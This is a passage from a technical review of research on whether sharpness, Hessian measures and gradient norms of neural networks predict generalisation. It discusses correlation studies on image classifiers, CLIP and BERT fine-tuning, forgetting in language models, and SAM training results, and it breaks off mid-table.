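Both sharpness measures scale the change in each weight to its size. The trace describes the limit of tiny changes, whereas the large noise has a standard deviation of half each weight's size. For ResNet-18, the error rates correspond to a τ of −0.11 for the trace and 0.73 for the large noise. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is about as poor a predictor as the trace. Its large-perturbation version is also much better, but has a higher error rate than average noise in every row of the table.

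This helps reconcile the Hessian's poor record with the success of sharpness in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Their measures increase the perturbation until the network misclassifies a tenth of the training examples, so they always depend on the loss well beyond the immediate surroundings of the solution. The successful measures also describe something other than the curvature in most of the theory, because a Taylor expansion around the minimum gives little information about the loss when every weight changes by half.

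Sharpness is not always the best single measure, even at this scale. For VGG-13 with batch normalisation, the weight norm is wrong for fewer pairs than sharpness is, and the path norm is wrong for fewer still, at 16.6%. For ResNet-18, the path norm is wrong for only 8.3% of pairs.

The output norm is the overall size of the network's logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average logit. It does best of the four measures on all three architectures without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues recommend it as a measure of complexity because it depends only on the function. But they define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss, which may explain part of its success. Since all the training losses are close to zero, the gap is almost equal to the test loss. Larger logits increase the loss on each test mistake, so if two networks made the same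 mistakes, the one with the larger output norm would have the larger gap. Larger logits could also inflate the rise in loss under heavy noise. Ranking the networks by the gap in error rate would show how much of the correlation remains without these effects.

Combining sharpness with the output norm lowers the rate of wrong predictions to 1.5% for ResNet-18 and 2.8% for VGG-13. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the comparison only counts pairs on which the two measures agree. If two measures were wrong 13.3% and 25.7% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 5% of the cases where they agree. ResNet-18's 1.5% is well below that, so its two measures seem to tend to be wrong on different pairs. For the wide residual network without batch normalisation, independent errors would give a rate of 26%, and the actual rate is 31.3%.

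The choice of complexity measure matters most when different kinds of network are ranked together. Cheng and colleagues pooled the four sets of CIFAR-10 networks in the table. Among pairs of networks that sharpness under large noise and the output norm ranked the same way, 2.1% were ranked wrongly. With the weight norm in place of the output norm, the error rate was 29.9%. Adding networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, raised the error rate for sharpness and the output norm to 6.6%.

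### How evenly the curvature is spread

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, also think that the trace and the largest eigenvalue miss what matters, but they stay with the Hessian. In their view, a network generalises well if its curvature is spread evenly over many directions. They take the Hessian of a single layer, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is then

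−1/(1 − α) · log Σ pᵢ^α,

where the order α is a positive number other than 1. The measure is 0, its highest value, if all the curvature lies in one direction. It is −log k if k eigenvalues are equal. A larger α gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

Rényi sharpness depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total, so multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant does not change it. Rescaling ReLU layers therefore does not change it either. Unlike sharpness in the usual sense, it does not measure how much the loss rises when the weights move. A layer with eigenvalues of 4 and 1 has the same Rényi sharpness as one with eigenvalues of 400 and 100.

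Zhang, Sun and Liu trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate, optimiser and strength of weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a higher rank correlation with the gap in loss than the Hessian trace, the Fisher–Rao norm, the weight norm, a PAC-Bayes flatness measure, ordinary sharpness and adaptive sharpness.

The comparison favours the new measure in one respect. For each layer, the researchers tried several values of α and reported the one with the highest correlation. Choosing the best of several noisy correlations inflates the result, and calculating the measure separately for every layer gives more chances to find a high one. They gave ordinary and adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by trying 13 radii, but the trace and the weight norm have no parameters to tune.

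They also offer a rule for choosing α in advance. α should be below 1 if a layer has a group of medium-sized eigenvalues between the near-zero ones and the largest, and above 1 otherwise. The best value fell on the predicted side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, or 89%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a fairer test would fix α by the rule and then compute the correlation on new networks.

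Rényi sharpness also conflicts with the soft rank of Shoham and colleagues, another recent measure with a high reported correlation. The two disagree on the earlier pair of networks, one with a single eigenvalue of 100 and the other with a million eigenvalues of 0.001, if each Hessian is treated as that of one layer. Soft rank strongly favours the first network. Rényi sharpness strongly favours the second, with a value of −13.8 against 0, because the second network's curvature is perfectly even. Both measures could still do well on real networks if their spectra differ mainly in other ways. Computing both on the same set of networks would show which, if either, captures the property that matters.

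## Correlation studies on transformers, fine-tuned models and shifted test data

The studies described so far mostly rank small convolutional networks by how well they classify images like those they trained on. Many current models are transformers pretrained on a large dataset, fine-tuned on a smaller one and then used on inputs unlike either. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness still predicts performance in this setting and found that it mostly doesn't. On shifted test data, which comes from a different source than the training data, flatter models often did worse. Later studies found stronger correlations in transformers, but sometimes sharper models generalised better, the opposite of what the flat-minima idea predicts.

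### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Andriushchenko and colleagues state two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness is highly correlated with generalisation, which would suggest a possible causal link. The weak one is that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well, regardless of how well the others do.

They compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples, because the geometric argument concerns different points on one loss surface. This excluded comparisons between models of different widths or depths, which Jiang and colleagues had included.

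Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change by a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%. They computed it on groups of 256 training examples and averaged the results. They also measured average-case sharpness with random noise, and computed both versions with and without logit normalisation, which removes the effect of a classifier's confidence. They correlated sharpness with test error, and using the generalisation gap instead made little difference.

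### Results on ImageNet, CLIP and BERT models

The table gives Kendall's τ between adaptive sharpness and test error, at the middle of the three radii tried for each measure. A positive value means flatter models did better. In pools of this size, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 if sharpness and test error were unrelated.

| Models | Test data | Worst case, normalised logits | Worst case, raw logits | Average case, normalised logits | Average case, raw logits |
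|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| | ImageNet-A (shifted) | −0.07 | −0.41 | 0.29 | −0.47 |
| 54 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| | ImageNet-A (shifted) | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| | ImageNet-R (shifted) | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
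| | ImageNet-A (shifted) | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 50 BERT models | MNLI | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.37 | −0.34 |
| | HANS, lexical overlap (shifted) | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.48 | −0.58 |

The 56 vision transformers were trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They covered every combination of seven kinds of data augmentation, two strengths of weight decay, two learning rates in a final training stage, and training with or without dropout and stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training). Their test errors varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. Worst-case sharpness with normalised logits separated the models with dropout from those without, but the two groups did not differ in test error. With raw logits, the flattest models tended to have the highest test errors.

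Average-case sharpness with normalised logits is an exception. Its τ on ImageNet was between 0.42 and 0.46 at all three radii, and the flattest models had low test errors there. Given this result, Andriushchenko and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that none of their settings supports either hypothesis. But the exception did not extend to the 54 transformers of the same design pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset. When the researchers pooled both groups, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalised better, yet their worst-case sharpness was much higher and their average-case sharpness was about equal or higher.

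The models tested were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and 71 versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths, weight decay, label smoothing and augmentation. Worst-case sharpness hardly predicted their errors on ImageNet, but the sharper models did better on ImageNet-R (paintings and cartoons of the same objects) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers). The average-case results depended on the radius. With normalised logits, the correlation τ on ImageNet-R rose from −0.36 at the smallest radius to 0.26 at the largest.

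The BERT models are a cleaner test because they differ only in random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training data. All were trained on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their MNLI scores were nearly the same, so there was little variation for sharpness to predict. Their scores differed far more on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs for which shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as assuming that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" because the words are the same. On such pairs, the error rate ranged from about 45% to 95%.

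Worst-case sharpness was almost unrelated to these errors. Average-case sharpness had a τ as low as −0.58, far outside the range expected by chance, and the sharper models again did better. On another part of HANS, the same measure had a τ of 0.16.

### Why fine-tuning can reverse the sign

Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains the CLIP results. Higher learning rates gave flatter CLIP models, as in training from scratch. But a high learning rate that helps a network trained from scratch can harm CLIP, which starts with features learned from far more images than ImageNet contains. These features help the model recognise painted or sketched objects, and a high learning rate changes them more during fine-tuning. The flattest models may therefore have lost most of CLIP's robustness.

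This would explain why the correlation is close to zero on ImageNet but clearly negative on shifted data. However, the researchers could not isolate the effect because the CLIP models differ in several settings. The same explanation cannot account for the BERT results, since all of those models were trained with the same learning rate.

Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, found the same negative relationship in nine fine-tuned CLIP models tested on ImageNet-A. The study measured sharpness on the shifted images, so it does not test whether the training data alone could have predicted the result. Abdollahpoorrostam also examined when averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original CLIP, which often improves accuracy on shifted data, fails. The paper proposes that the sharpness of single layers is more informative than the whole network's,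 because models for which averaging failed had at least one layer with almost no sharpness. But the comparison covers only four models, and the successful ones also had such a layer at their best average.

Zou and colleagues found contrary evidence on a smaller task. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits rotated by several angles and tested them on an angle missing from the training data. They used four training methods with six random seeds each, and flatter networks were more accurate at all four test angles. Researchers normally train such small digit classifiers from scratch, so these probably had no pretrained features to damage. However, one of the four methods, SWAD, is designed to find flat minima, so some of the trend could reflect differences between the methods.

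Sharpness early in training is no better a predictor. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) first updated only the last layers of a network, then unfroze the others one block at a time. When networks were trained from scratch this way, early sharpness was higher than in normal training, but results on shifted data improved. Accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits rose from 33% to between 52% and 54%, while accuracy on clean digits barely fell. In fine-tuned vision transformers, different measures of sharpness changed inconsistently.

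Liu and Gurevych found that sharpness might help decide when to unfreeze layers. In the from-scratch experiments, unfreezing layers once sharpness had stabilised gave better results on shifted data than a randomly chosen schedule in 60% of comparisons, only slightly better than chance. Using the trace of the Fisher information matrix instead, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to the weights, gave better results than the random schedule in 83% of comparisons.

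### Models that stop short of a minimum

Most ImageNet models do not reach near-zero training error, so their loss still has a nonzero gradient. At small radii, worst-case adaptive sharpness therefore mostly reflects that gradient instead of the curvature.

The slope alone could produce a negative correlation. Strong augmentation and dropout tend to make a model less confident about its training images, which means larger gradients, but they also often lower test error. Such a model would look sharp and generalise well, even if curvature affected neither.

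The slope cannot account for all the negative results, because it cancels out of average-case sharpness, which also had a τ of −0.44 on ImageNet with raw logits. To test the explanation directly, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed networks much closer to a minimum.

### Controlled runs on CIFAR-10

The researchers trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. The networks differed in learning rate and in whether they trained with strong augmentation, mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) or SAM, whose radius also varied. They tested 12 definitions of sharpness at four radii each.

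| Definitions of sharpness | Range of τ, ResNet-18 | Range of τ, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Adaptive, raw logits | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.68 to −0.07 |
| Adaptive, normalised logits | −0.52 to 0.30 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

No definition of sharpness had a τ above 0.30 for the ResNets, and all 48 values for the transformers were negative. Training closer to a minimum therefore did not make sharpness a good predictor of generalisation. Correcting for weight scale did not help either. For the ResNets, standard sharpness had a positive τ at every radius, while adaptive sharpness with raw logits had a negative τ in 14 of 16 cases.

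Within each group of ResNets that shared the same augmentation and mixup settings, however, many definitions of sharpness correlated strongly with test error, and worst-case adaptive sharpness with normalised logits did best. An invented example shows how such a correlation can disappear when the groups are pooled. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 6%, 7% and 8%, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 3%, 4% and 5%. Within each group, τ is 1. But in all nine pairs with one network from each group, the sharper network has the lower error, so τ over all 15 pairs is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

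Cheng and colleagues' large-noise measure ordered 87% of ResNet-18 pairs correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues' 2023 study, which used slightly smaller noise and raw logits, found a τ of −0.31, meaning that only about 35% of pairs were in the right order. The choice of models may partly explain the conflict. Cheng and colleagues did not vary augmentation or mixup, so their pool resembles one of the groups in which sharpness predicts generalisation. They also predicted the gap in loss, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues predicted the error rate.

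Among the transformers, only the group with augmentation showed some positive correlation. Andriushchenko and colleagues think a higher learning rate still helped the network fit the data better with strong augmentation, whereas without it every run had converged and the learning rate no longer mattered. Transformers whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

The weak hypothesis did no better. For two combinations of sharpness definition and radius, the flattest ResNets also generalised best, but almost equally flat ones generalised much worse. The flattest transformers never generalised best. For the ResNets, the correlations were generally weaker or more negative on images with noise, blur and other corruptions. Varying the number of examples per group from 16 to 128 did not change the pattern.

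### Correcting for the symmetries of attention

The symmetries of attention may distort adaptive sharpness in transformers. Da Silva and colleagues proposed geodesic sharpness, which approximately corrects for these symmetries, in two versions that define distance differently. They tested how it correlated with the generalisation gap in error rate across the same 72 CLIP models and 35 BERT models from the same collection.

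| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The correction made both correlations stronger, which supports the suspicion that symmetries had hidden part of the relationship. But the correlation on ImageNet is negative, so in about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, the sharper one had the smaller gap. The BERT result has the expected sign but is less certain, because a τ of 0.38 with 35 models is only about three standard deviations from zero.

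A small gap between training and test error also doesn't guarantee a low test error. If a model fits its training images poorly, both errors are high and the gap can be small. Such a model is likely to have a larger gradient, so it may look sharp. This could contribute to the −0.71 correlation, although Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their own sharpness measures gave similar results for test error and for the gap.

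These results qualify the 2023 finding but don't overturn it. Sharpness can be strongly related to generalisation in transformers, but nobody can yet tell from the training data whether flatter or sharper models will do better. Da Silva and colleagues write that the measure is of limited use for prediction because the sign of the correlation changes.

### Language models

Direct tests on language models are rare. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) includes one on GPT-2 and finds that ordinary sharpness is not a reliable guide to generalisation. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap in loss. A measure the paper derives from training dynamics did better.

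Even less is known about LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models by adding the product of two small matrices to each large weight matrix. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed how sharpness relates to generalisation in LoRA. Da Silva and colleagues point out that LoRA has the same kind of symmetry as attention, because many pairs of small matrices have the same product. A naive measurement of sharpness would therefore have the same flaw for LoRA as it does for attention.

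Most recent work on language models instead tests whether sharpness predicts how much a model forgets when its weights change after pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examined versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different stages of pretraining. Longer pretraining kept improving the base model, but past a certain point it made the fine-tuned model worse. Weight changes of equal size also harmed longer-trained models more.

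*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) links forgetting during fine-tuning to curvature. After long pretraining, the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion should determine how much fine-tuning raises the loss.

Researchers pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with AdamW or SAM and then fine-tuned them on five datasets. In their main example, they fine-tuned a model with 60 million weights to write code. At equal performance on the new task, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and 0.1 for the SAM model. SAM kept its advantage when they compared base models with equal pretraining loss, so its effect was not just that of shorter training. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final phase of learning-rate decay also reduced this forgetting.

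The benefit carried over to a larger model. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, using either the standard recipe or SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower on benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, however, it lost 31% less performance than the standard version on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on an instruction-following dataset. It also lost 40% less performance when each weight was stored in 4 bits. The paper gives contradictory accounts of whether SAM helped on a fourth dataset, on music.

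This is good evidence that flatness protects a model against later changes to its weights, which is close to what sharpness measures by definition, but not that flatter models do better on new data. In the smaller experiments, the pretraining loss on held-out text was similar or worse with SAM before fine-tuning. As the peak learning rate rose, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning fell steadily, but the held-out loss was lowest at a moderate rate, so the flattest of these models did not generalise best.

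Watts and colleagues raised the learning rate during pretraining, which made the pretraining loss less sensitive to later changes to the weights, whereas the CLIP models had a high learning rate during fine-tuning, which may have caused the damaging changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss, which does not directly measure how well the pretrained abilities survive.

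The quadratic term only roughly predicts how much a model forgets. It usually overestimated forgetting, and the error grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. Watts and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to lower curvature rather than smaller weight changes, but finding lower curvature does not by itself rule out smaller changes. They studied only supervised fine-tuning and compression, so it remains open whether pretraining to a flatter minimum helps before reinforcement learning or training on human preferences.

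## Studies of the gradient norm itself as a predictor

The gradient norm approximates sharpness away from a minimum and takes little compute to calculate, so researchers have tried using it alone to rank networks. Some report correlations above 0.8 with test accuracy, which few sharpness measures reach. But gradients also shrink as a network fits its training data, and that alone could produce most of these correlations.

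### Four quantities with one name

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and g the average over all examples. "Gradient norm" can mean the norm of g, the average norm of the gᵢ, the norm of the average over one batch, or any of these for the last layer alone. If V is the average squared distance between gᵢ and g, then

average of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖g‖² + V,

average of ‖batch gradient‖² ≈ ‖g‖² + V/B,

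where B is the batch size. At a minimum g is zero, but V need not be. In the earlier example with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², where the two gradients cancel at w = 0, a random batch of 64 still typically has a gradient norm of about 1/8. Late in training, the norm on one batch therefore mostly reflects V, and it depends on the batch size.

Weight decay adds a term ½c‖w‖² to the training loss. If training reaches a minimum of the sum, the full gradient of the training loss is g = −cw, and its norm, c‖w‖, depends on the strength of the decay and the length of the weights but not on curvature. Gat and colleagues prove a bound that uses a different gradient norm, taken with respect to the input rather than the weights.

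### Separating fit from sensitivity

For a network with one output f and squared error,

‖gᵢ‖ = |fᵢ − yᵢ| · ‖∇fᵢ‖.

The gradient norm on an example is the product of the remaining error and the sensitivity of the output to the weights. Only the sensitivity is related to sharpness. A network with an error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 10 has a gradient norm of 0.1, while one with an error of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1 has a gradient norm of 0.5. The first network looks flatter by gradient norm, although the part of its curvature that comes from sensitivity is 100 times as large.

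Training can even leave the sharper of two losses with the smaller gradient, because the loss falls faster in directions of higher curvature. For example, the losses ½w² and 2w² have curvatures 1 and 4. If gradient descent starts at w = 1 on each and runs in tiny steps for one unit of time (the number of steps times the learning rate), the flatter loss's gradient falls from 1 to 0.37 and the sharper one's falls from 4 to 0.07.

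If training loss varies between networks, a small gradient could come from either a good fit or low curvature. Comparing networks at equal training loss largely removes this problem. For a one-parameter quadratic with curvature a and loss L, the gradient norm is √(2aL), so at equal loss the sharper minimum has the larger gradient. With many parameters and a minimum loss of zero, ‖g‖²/(2L) is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with the most weight on directions that still contribute to the gradient.

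For the last layer of a classifier, the gradient on one example is (p − y)zᵀ, where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and z is the list of activations entering the layer. The gradient's norm is ‖p − y‖ · ‖z‖, so the sensitivity factor is the length of z, and the sensitivity of earlier layers doesn't appear. The other factor, ‖p − y‖, is close to the training loss. With ten classes, and equal probabilities for the nine wrong ones, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 90% has ‖p − y‖ = 0.105 and a cross-entropy of 0.105. At 99%, the values are 0.0105 and 0.0101.

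### The last-layer gradient on one batch

Wu and Summa (2026), in *No Validation, No Problem*, propose using the last-layer gradient norm on one batch to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of a network) without a validation set. They tested it on 25 ImageNet classifiers, usually with batches of 64 images. For each network, they correlated the norm with validation accuracy over 100 steps of training. The average correlation was −0.85 (−0.83 for convolutional networks and −0.88 for transformers), so smaller gradients went with higher accuracy.

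These correlations compare a network with itself at different times. Accuracy normally rises during training while the training loss falls, so almost any measure of fit would correlate strongly with accuracy. The obvious baseline is the training loss on the same batch, but for classification Wu and Summa use the classifier's confidence and its margin instead. The gradient norm generally matched or beat confidence.

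The norm was less successful at choosing a checkpoint. Wu and Summa smoothed it and picked the checkpoint where it was lowest in the last 80 steps. Across seven architectures, this checkpoint was on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best one in that window. Tuning the smoothing for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.12 points, but they treat this figure as an optimistic limit.

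Comparisons between different networks gave mixed results:

- Across five ResNets of different depths, the correlation with accuracy was −0.97 after dividing the gradient norm by the norm of the last layer's weights. Deeper ResNets usually do better on ImageNet, so depth alone might have ranked them just as well.
- Across six convolutional object detectors, the correlation with detection quality was −0.81, which is only just significant with so few models.
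- Across twelve models that outline objects in images, the rank correlation was about −0.98. But here the gradients came from 500 labelled validation images, and the same images served to score the models. The norm therefore measured error on the test data directly.
- When the task was to choose among pretrained networks from different families for a new dataset, the ranking broke down and the choice was close to chance.

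For a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, larger gradients were associated with better scores on a standard measure of image quality, the reverse of the pattern for classifiers.

Wu and Summa explain their results through sharpness. They approximate the gradient norm by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue times the distance to a minimum, and infer that a large gradient indicates high sharpness. But the distance should change more than the eigenvalue as a network approaches a minimum. The approximation also requires the displacement from the minimum to lie along the direction of greatest curvature. Wu and Summa describe the experiments as preliminary and leave tests of batch size, regularisation and training dynamics to later work.

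### When fitting the training data does harm

On clean data, training accuracy and validation accuracy usually rise together, so a measure of fit can be mistaken for a measure of generalisation. Wrong labels make the two accuracies diverge, because a network that memorises them gets better on the training set and worse on correctly labelled images. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) tracked several measures while a network overfitted a version of CIFAR-10 with labelling errors.

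| Measure | Rank correlation with training accuracy | Rank correlation with validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, whole network | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Gradient norm, last layer | 1.0 | about 0.48 |
| Hessian trace, last layer | 1.0 | about 0.48 |
| Gradient-weight alignment | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The gradient-norm figures are presumably absolute values, since the last-layer gradient should shrink as training accuracy rises. They match the prediction of the last-layer formula. The Hessian trace does no better because, under cross-entropy, the last layer's curvature also vanishes as the network becomes confident.

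Hölzl and colleagues propose gradient-weight alignment, which averages the cosine of the angle between the weights and each example's negative gradient, with a correction for outliers. The measure ignores the gradient's length, which can be erratic. In one run, the gradient norm reached about 7,160 at the twelfth pass through the data. Alignment is an imperfect predictor too, because it also rose sharply when a network began to memorise completely random labels.

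They also tested gradient disparity, the average distance between gradients on different batches, as a signal for when to stop training. Of the two stopping rules based on it, one consistently stopped too early and the other rarely triggered. For a small vision transformer on ImageNet, gradient disparity gave an average test accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 73.0% for a 10% validation set and 73.3% for alignment. The 0.3-point difference between the last two methods is much smaller than the 4.24-point gap in Wu and Summa's results, although the training setups differ.

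### Gradient variance at equal training loss

The large CIFAR-10 study by Jiang and colleagues is a fairer test of gradients because training stopped at a cross-entropy of about 0.01. This control matters because even the small remaining differences in training loss had an average score Ψ of 0.15 for predicting the generalisation gap. Gradient variance predicted the gap better than these differences did when measured at the end of training, but not after one pass through the data.

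| Setting varied | Gradient variance after one pass | Gradient variance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Depth | −0.52 | 0.14 |
| Optimiser | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Weight decay | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Width | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Near a minimum, the variance V nearly equals the average squared norm of the single-example gradients. With fit held nearly constant, differences in V should come mainly from sensitivity. This is the best evidence that gradient size contains some information about generalisation beyond fit. In the test that fixes up to two training settings, the final variance scored 0.033, higher than three of the four sharpness measures but lower than worst-case sharpness relative to the size of the weights, which scored 0.054. That measure also scored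 higher for each of the seven settings, so the gradient, which takes less compute, loses information.

However, networks with the same average loss can have different errors on individual examples. One that fits a few images badly can have a larger V than one whose loss is spread evenly.

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) combines gradient variance with curvature by using the trace of H⁻¹C, where C is the covariance of the single-example gradients. Shoham and colleagues derived the soft rank from the same trace. A steep direction in which the examples' gradients agree adds little to the trace, while a flat direction in which they disagree can add a lot. Across more than 5,000 models, the measure correlated with the generalisation gap only when networks were close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network's output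 changes almost linearly with its weights during training.

In a one-weight model with squared error, dividing C by H cancels the sensitivity and leaves a weighted average of the squared training errors. That average is zero for any network that fits its data exactly, whether or not it generalises, which may explain why the measure works poorly for such networks.

### The Fisher trace early in training

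*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) measures the trace of the Fisher information matrix near the start of training. This is the average squared norm of single-example gradients when each label is drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities instead of taken from the data. It depends on the network's confidence, because when the network is nearly certain of one class, that class is almost always drawn and the resulting gradient is tiny.

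To compare networks at a similar stage, they recorded the trace when the training loss first crossed a fixed threshold, which happened after two to seven passes through the data. They set the threshold for each dataset near the point where the trace usually peaks. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks with a lower early trace reached a higher final test accuracy.

Each of these comparisons covers only three learning rates, repeated with different random seeds. Three values would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the learning rate may affect both the trace and the accuracy. Further runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that varied the batch size gave similar results, but batch size could also affect both.

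Jiang and colleagues' weak result for gradient variance after one pass doesn't necessarily contradict this. They measured the variance after a fixed amount of data, when some networks had fitted much more of the data than others. Its score was worst when depth varied, and Jastrzębski and colleagues didn't vary depth. The score was 0.38 when only the learning rate varied.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also examined whether the early trace predicts sharpness at the end of training. They trained two residual networks on CIFAR-100 for 20 passes, one with strong and one with weak regularisation. They then continued training each network eight times with different random seeds, always with weak regularisation. The runs that started from the high-trace network always ended in sharper minima, as measured by the Hessian trace at the point of best test accuracy. The early phase therefore had a lasting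 effect on curvature, but the two starting networks differed in more than their trace, so the experiment doesn't show that the trace was the cause.

*On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) adds up squared gradient norms over the whole training run instead of measuring the norm at one moment. The sum appears in a generalisation bound for gradient descent with added noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the sum was larger for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on the normal labels. This makes sense, since memorising arbitrary labels is harder, but it is an easy test. Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from datasets with random labels may not hold in typical settings.

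### Accuracy, the gap and choosing a model

The studies differ in whether they hold the training loss fixed and in what they predict.

| Study | Quantity | Equal training loss? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Summa | Last-layer gradient on one batch | no | accuracy |
| Hölzl and colleagues | Gradient norm, whole network and last layer | no | validation accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gradient variance at the end | yes, approximately | generalisation gap |
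| Jastrzębski and colleagues | Early Fisher trace | yes, when measured | final test accuracy |

The sign of the correlation can depend on whether the outcome is test error or the generalisation gap. In a typical run on clean data, test error falls, but training error falls faster, so the gap widens. A gradient norm that falls throughout the run is then positively correlated with test error but negatively correlated with the gap. Wu and Summa's correlations are therefore not evidence that smaller gradients mean a smaller generalisation gap.

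A measure that correlates well with the gap can still be a poor guide to choosing a model. If a measure orders ten models perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, for a τ of 0.6, but anyone who chooses its top-ranked model gets the worst one. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) found a similar problem in practice. Its training-set measure correlated positively with the gap on most tasks, whereas summaries of the Hessian correlated weakly or negatively. But when the paper used its measure to choose models for shifted biological data, the choice was sometimes better and sometimes worse, and in some cases the measure favoured degenerate predictors.

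## Training experiments that penalise sharpness or the gradient norm

Researchers have to intervene in training to find out whether making a network flatter would make it generalise better, because correlations between sharpness and generalisation cannot show this. Since 2020 they have mostly done so with SAM or a gradient-norm penalty. Both methods usually lower the test error of image classifiers, but it is much less clear that they do so by reducing sharpness.

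### The cost of SAM

SAM computes two gradients for each batch of training examples, one to find the uphill move and one at the end of that move for the actual update. Computing gradients takes up most of the time in training, so a step of SAM takes about twice as long as a normal one. To give standard training the same amount of compute in their CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues trained each standard network both for the usual number of passes through the data and for twice as many, and kept the better result. They chose ρ using a tenth of the training set and repeated every experiment five times. SAM beat standard training in all their CIFAR comparisons even when they set ρ to 0.05 without tuning it.

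Later work reduced the extra compute by using SAM for only part of training. Watts and colleagues pretrained a small language model and switched to SAM for the last 10% of the steps, while the learning rate was falling. This added about 10% to the compute, compared with 100% for using SAM throughout, and kept much of SAM's protection against forgetting.

### Results on image classifiers

With basic data augmentation, SAM lowered the test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. The gain was smaller for networks that already used heavy regularisation. The best network that Foret and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 improved only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

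On ImageNet they trained three ResNets with and without SAM for different lengths of time.

| Network | Passes | Standard test error | SAM test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| | 200 | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| | 400 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 100 | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| | 200 | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| | 400 | 22.3% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| | 200 | 20.3% | 18.5% |
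| | 400 | 20.9% | 18.4% |

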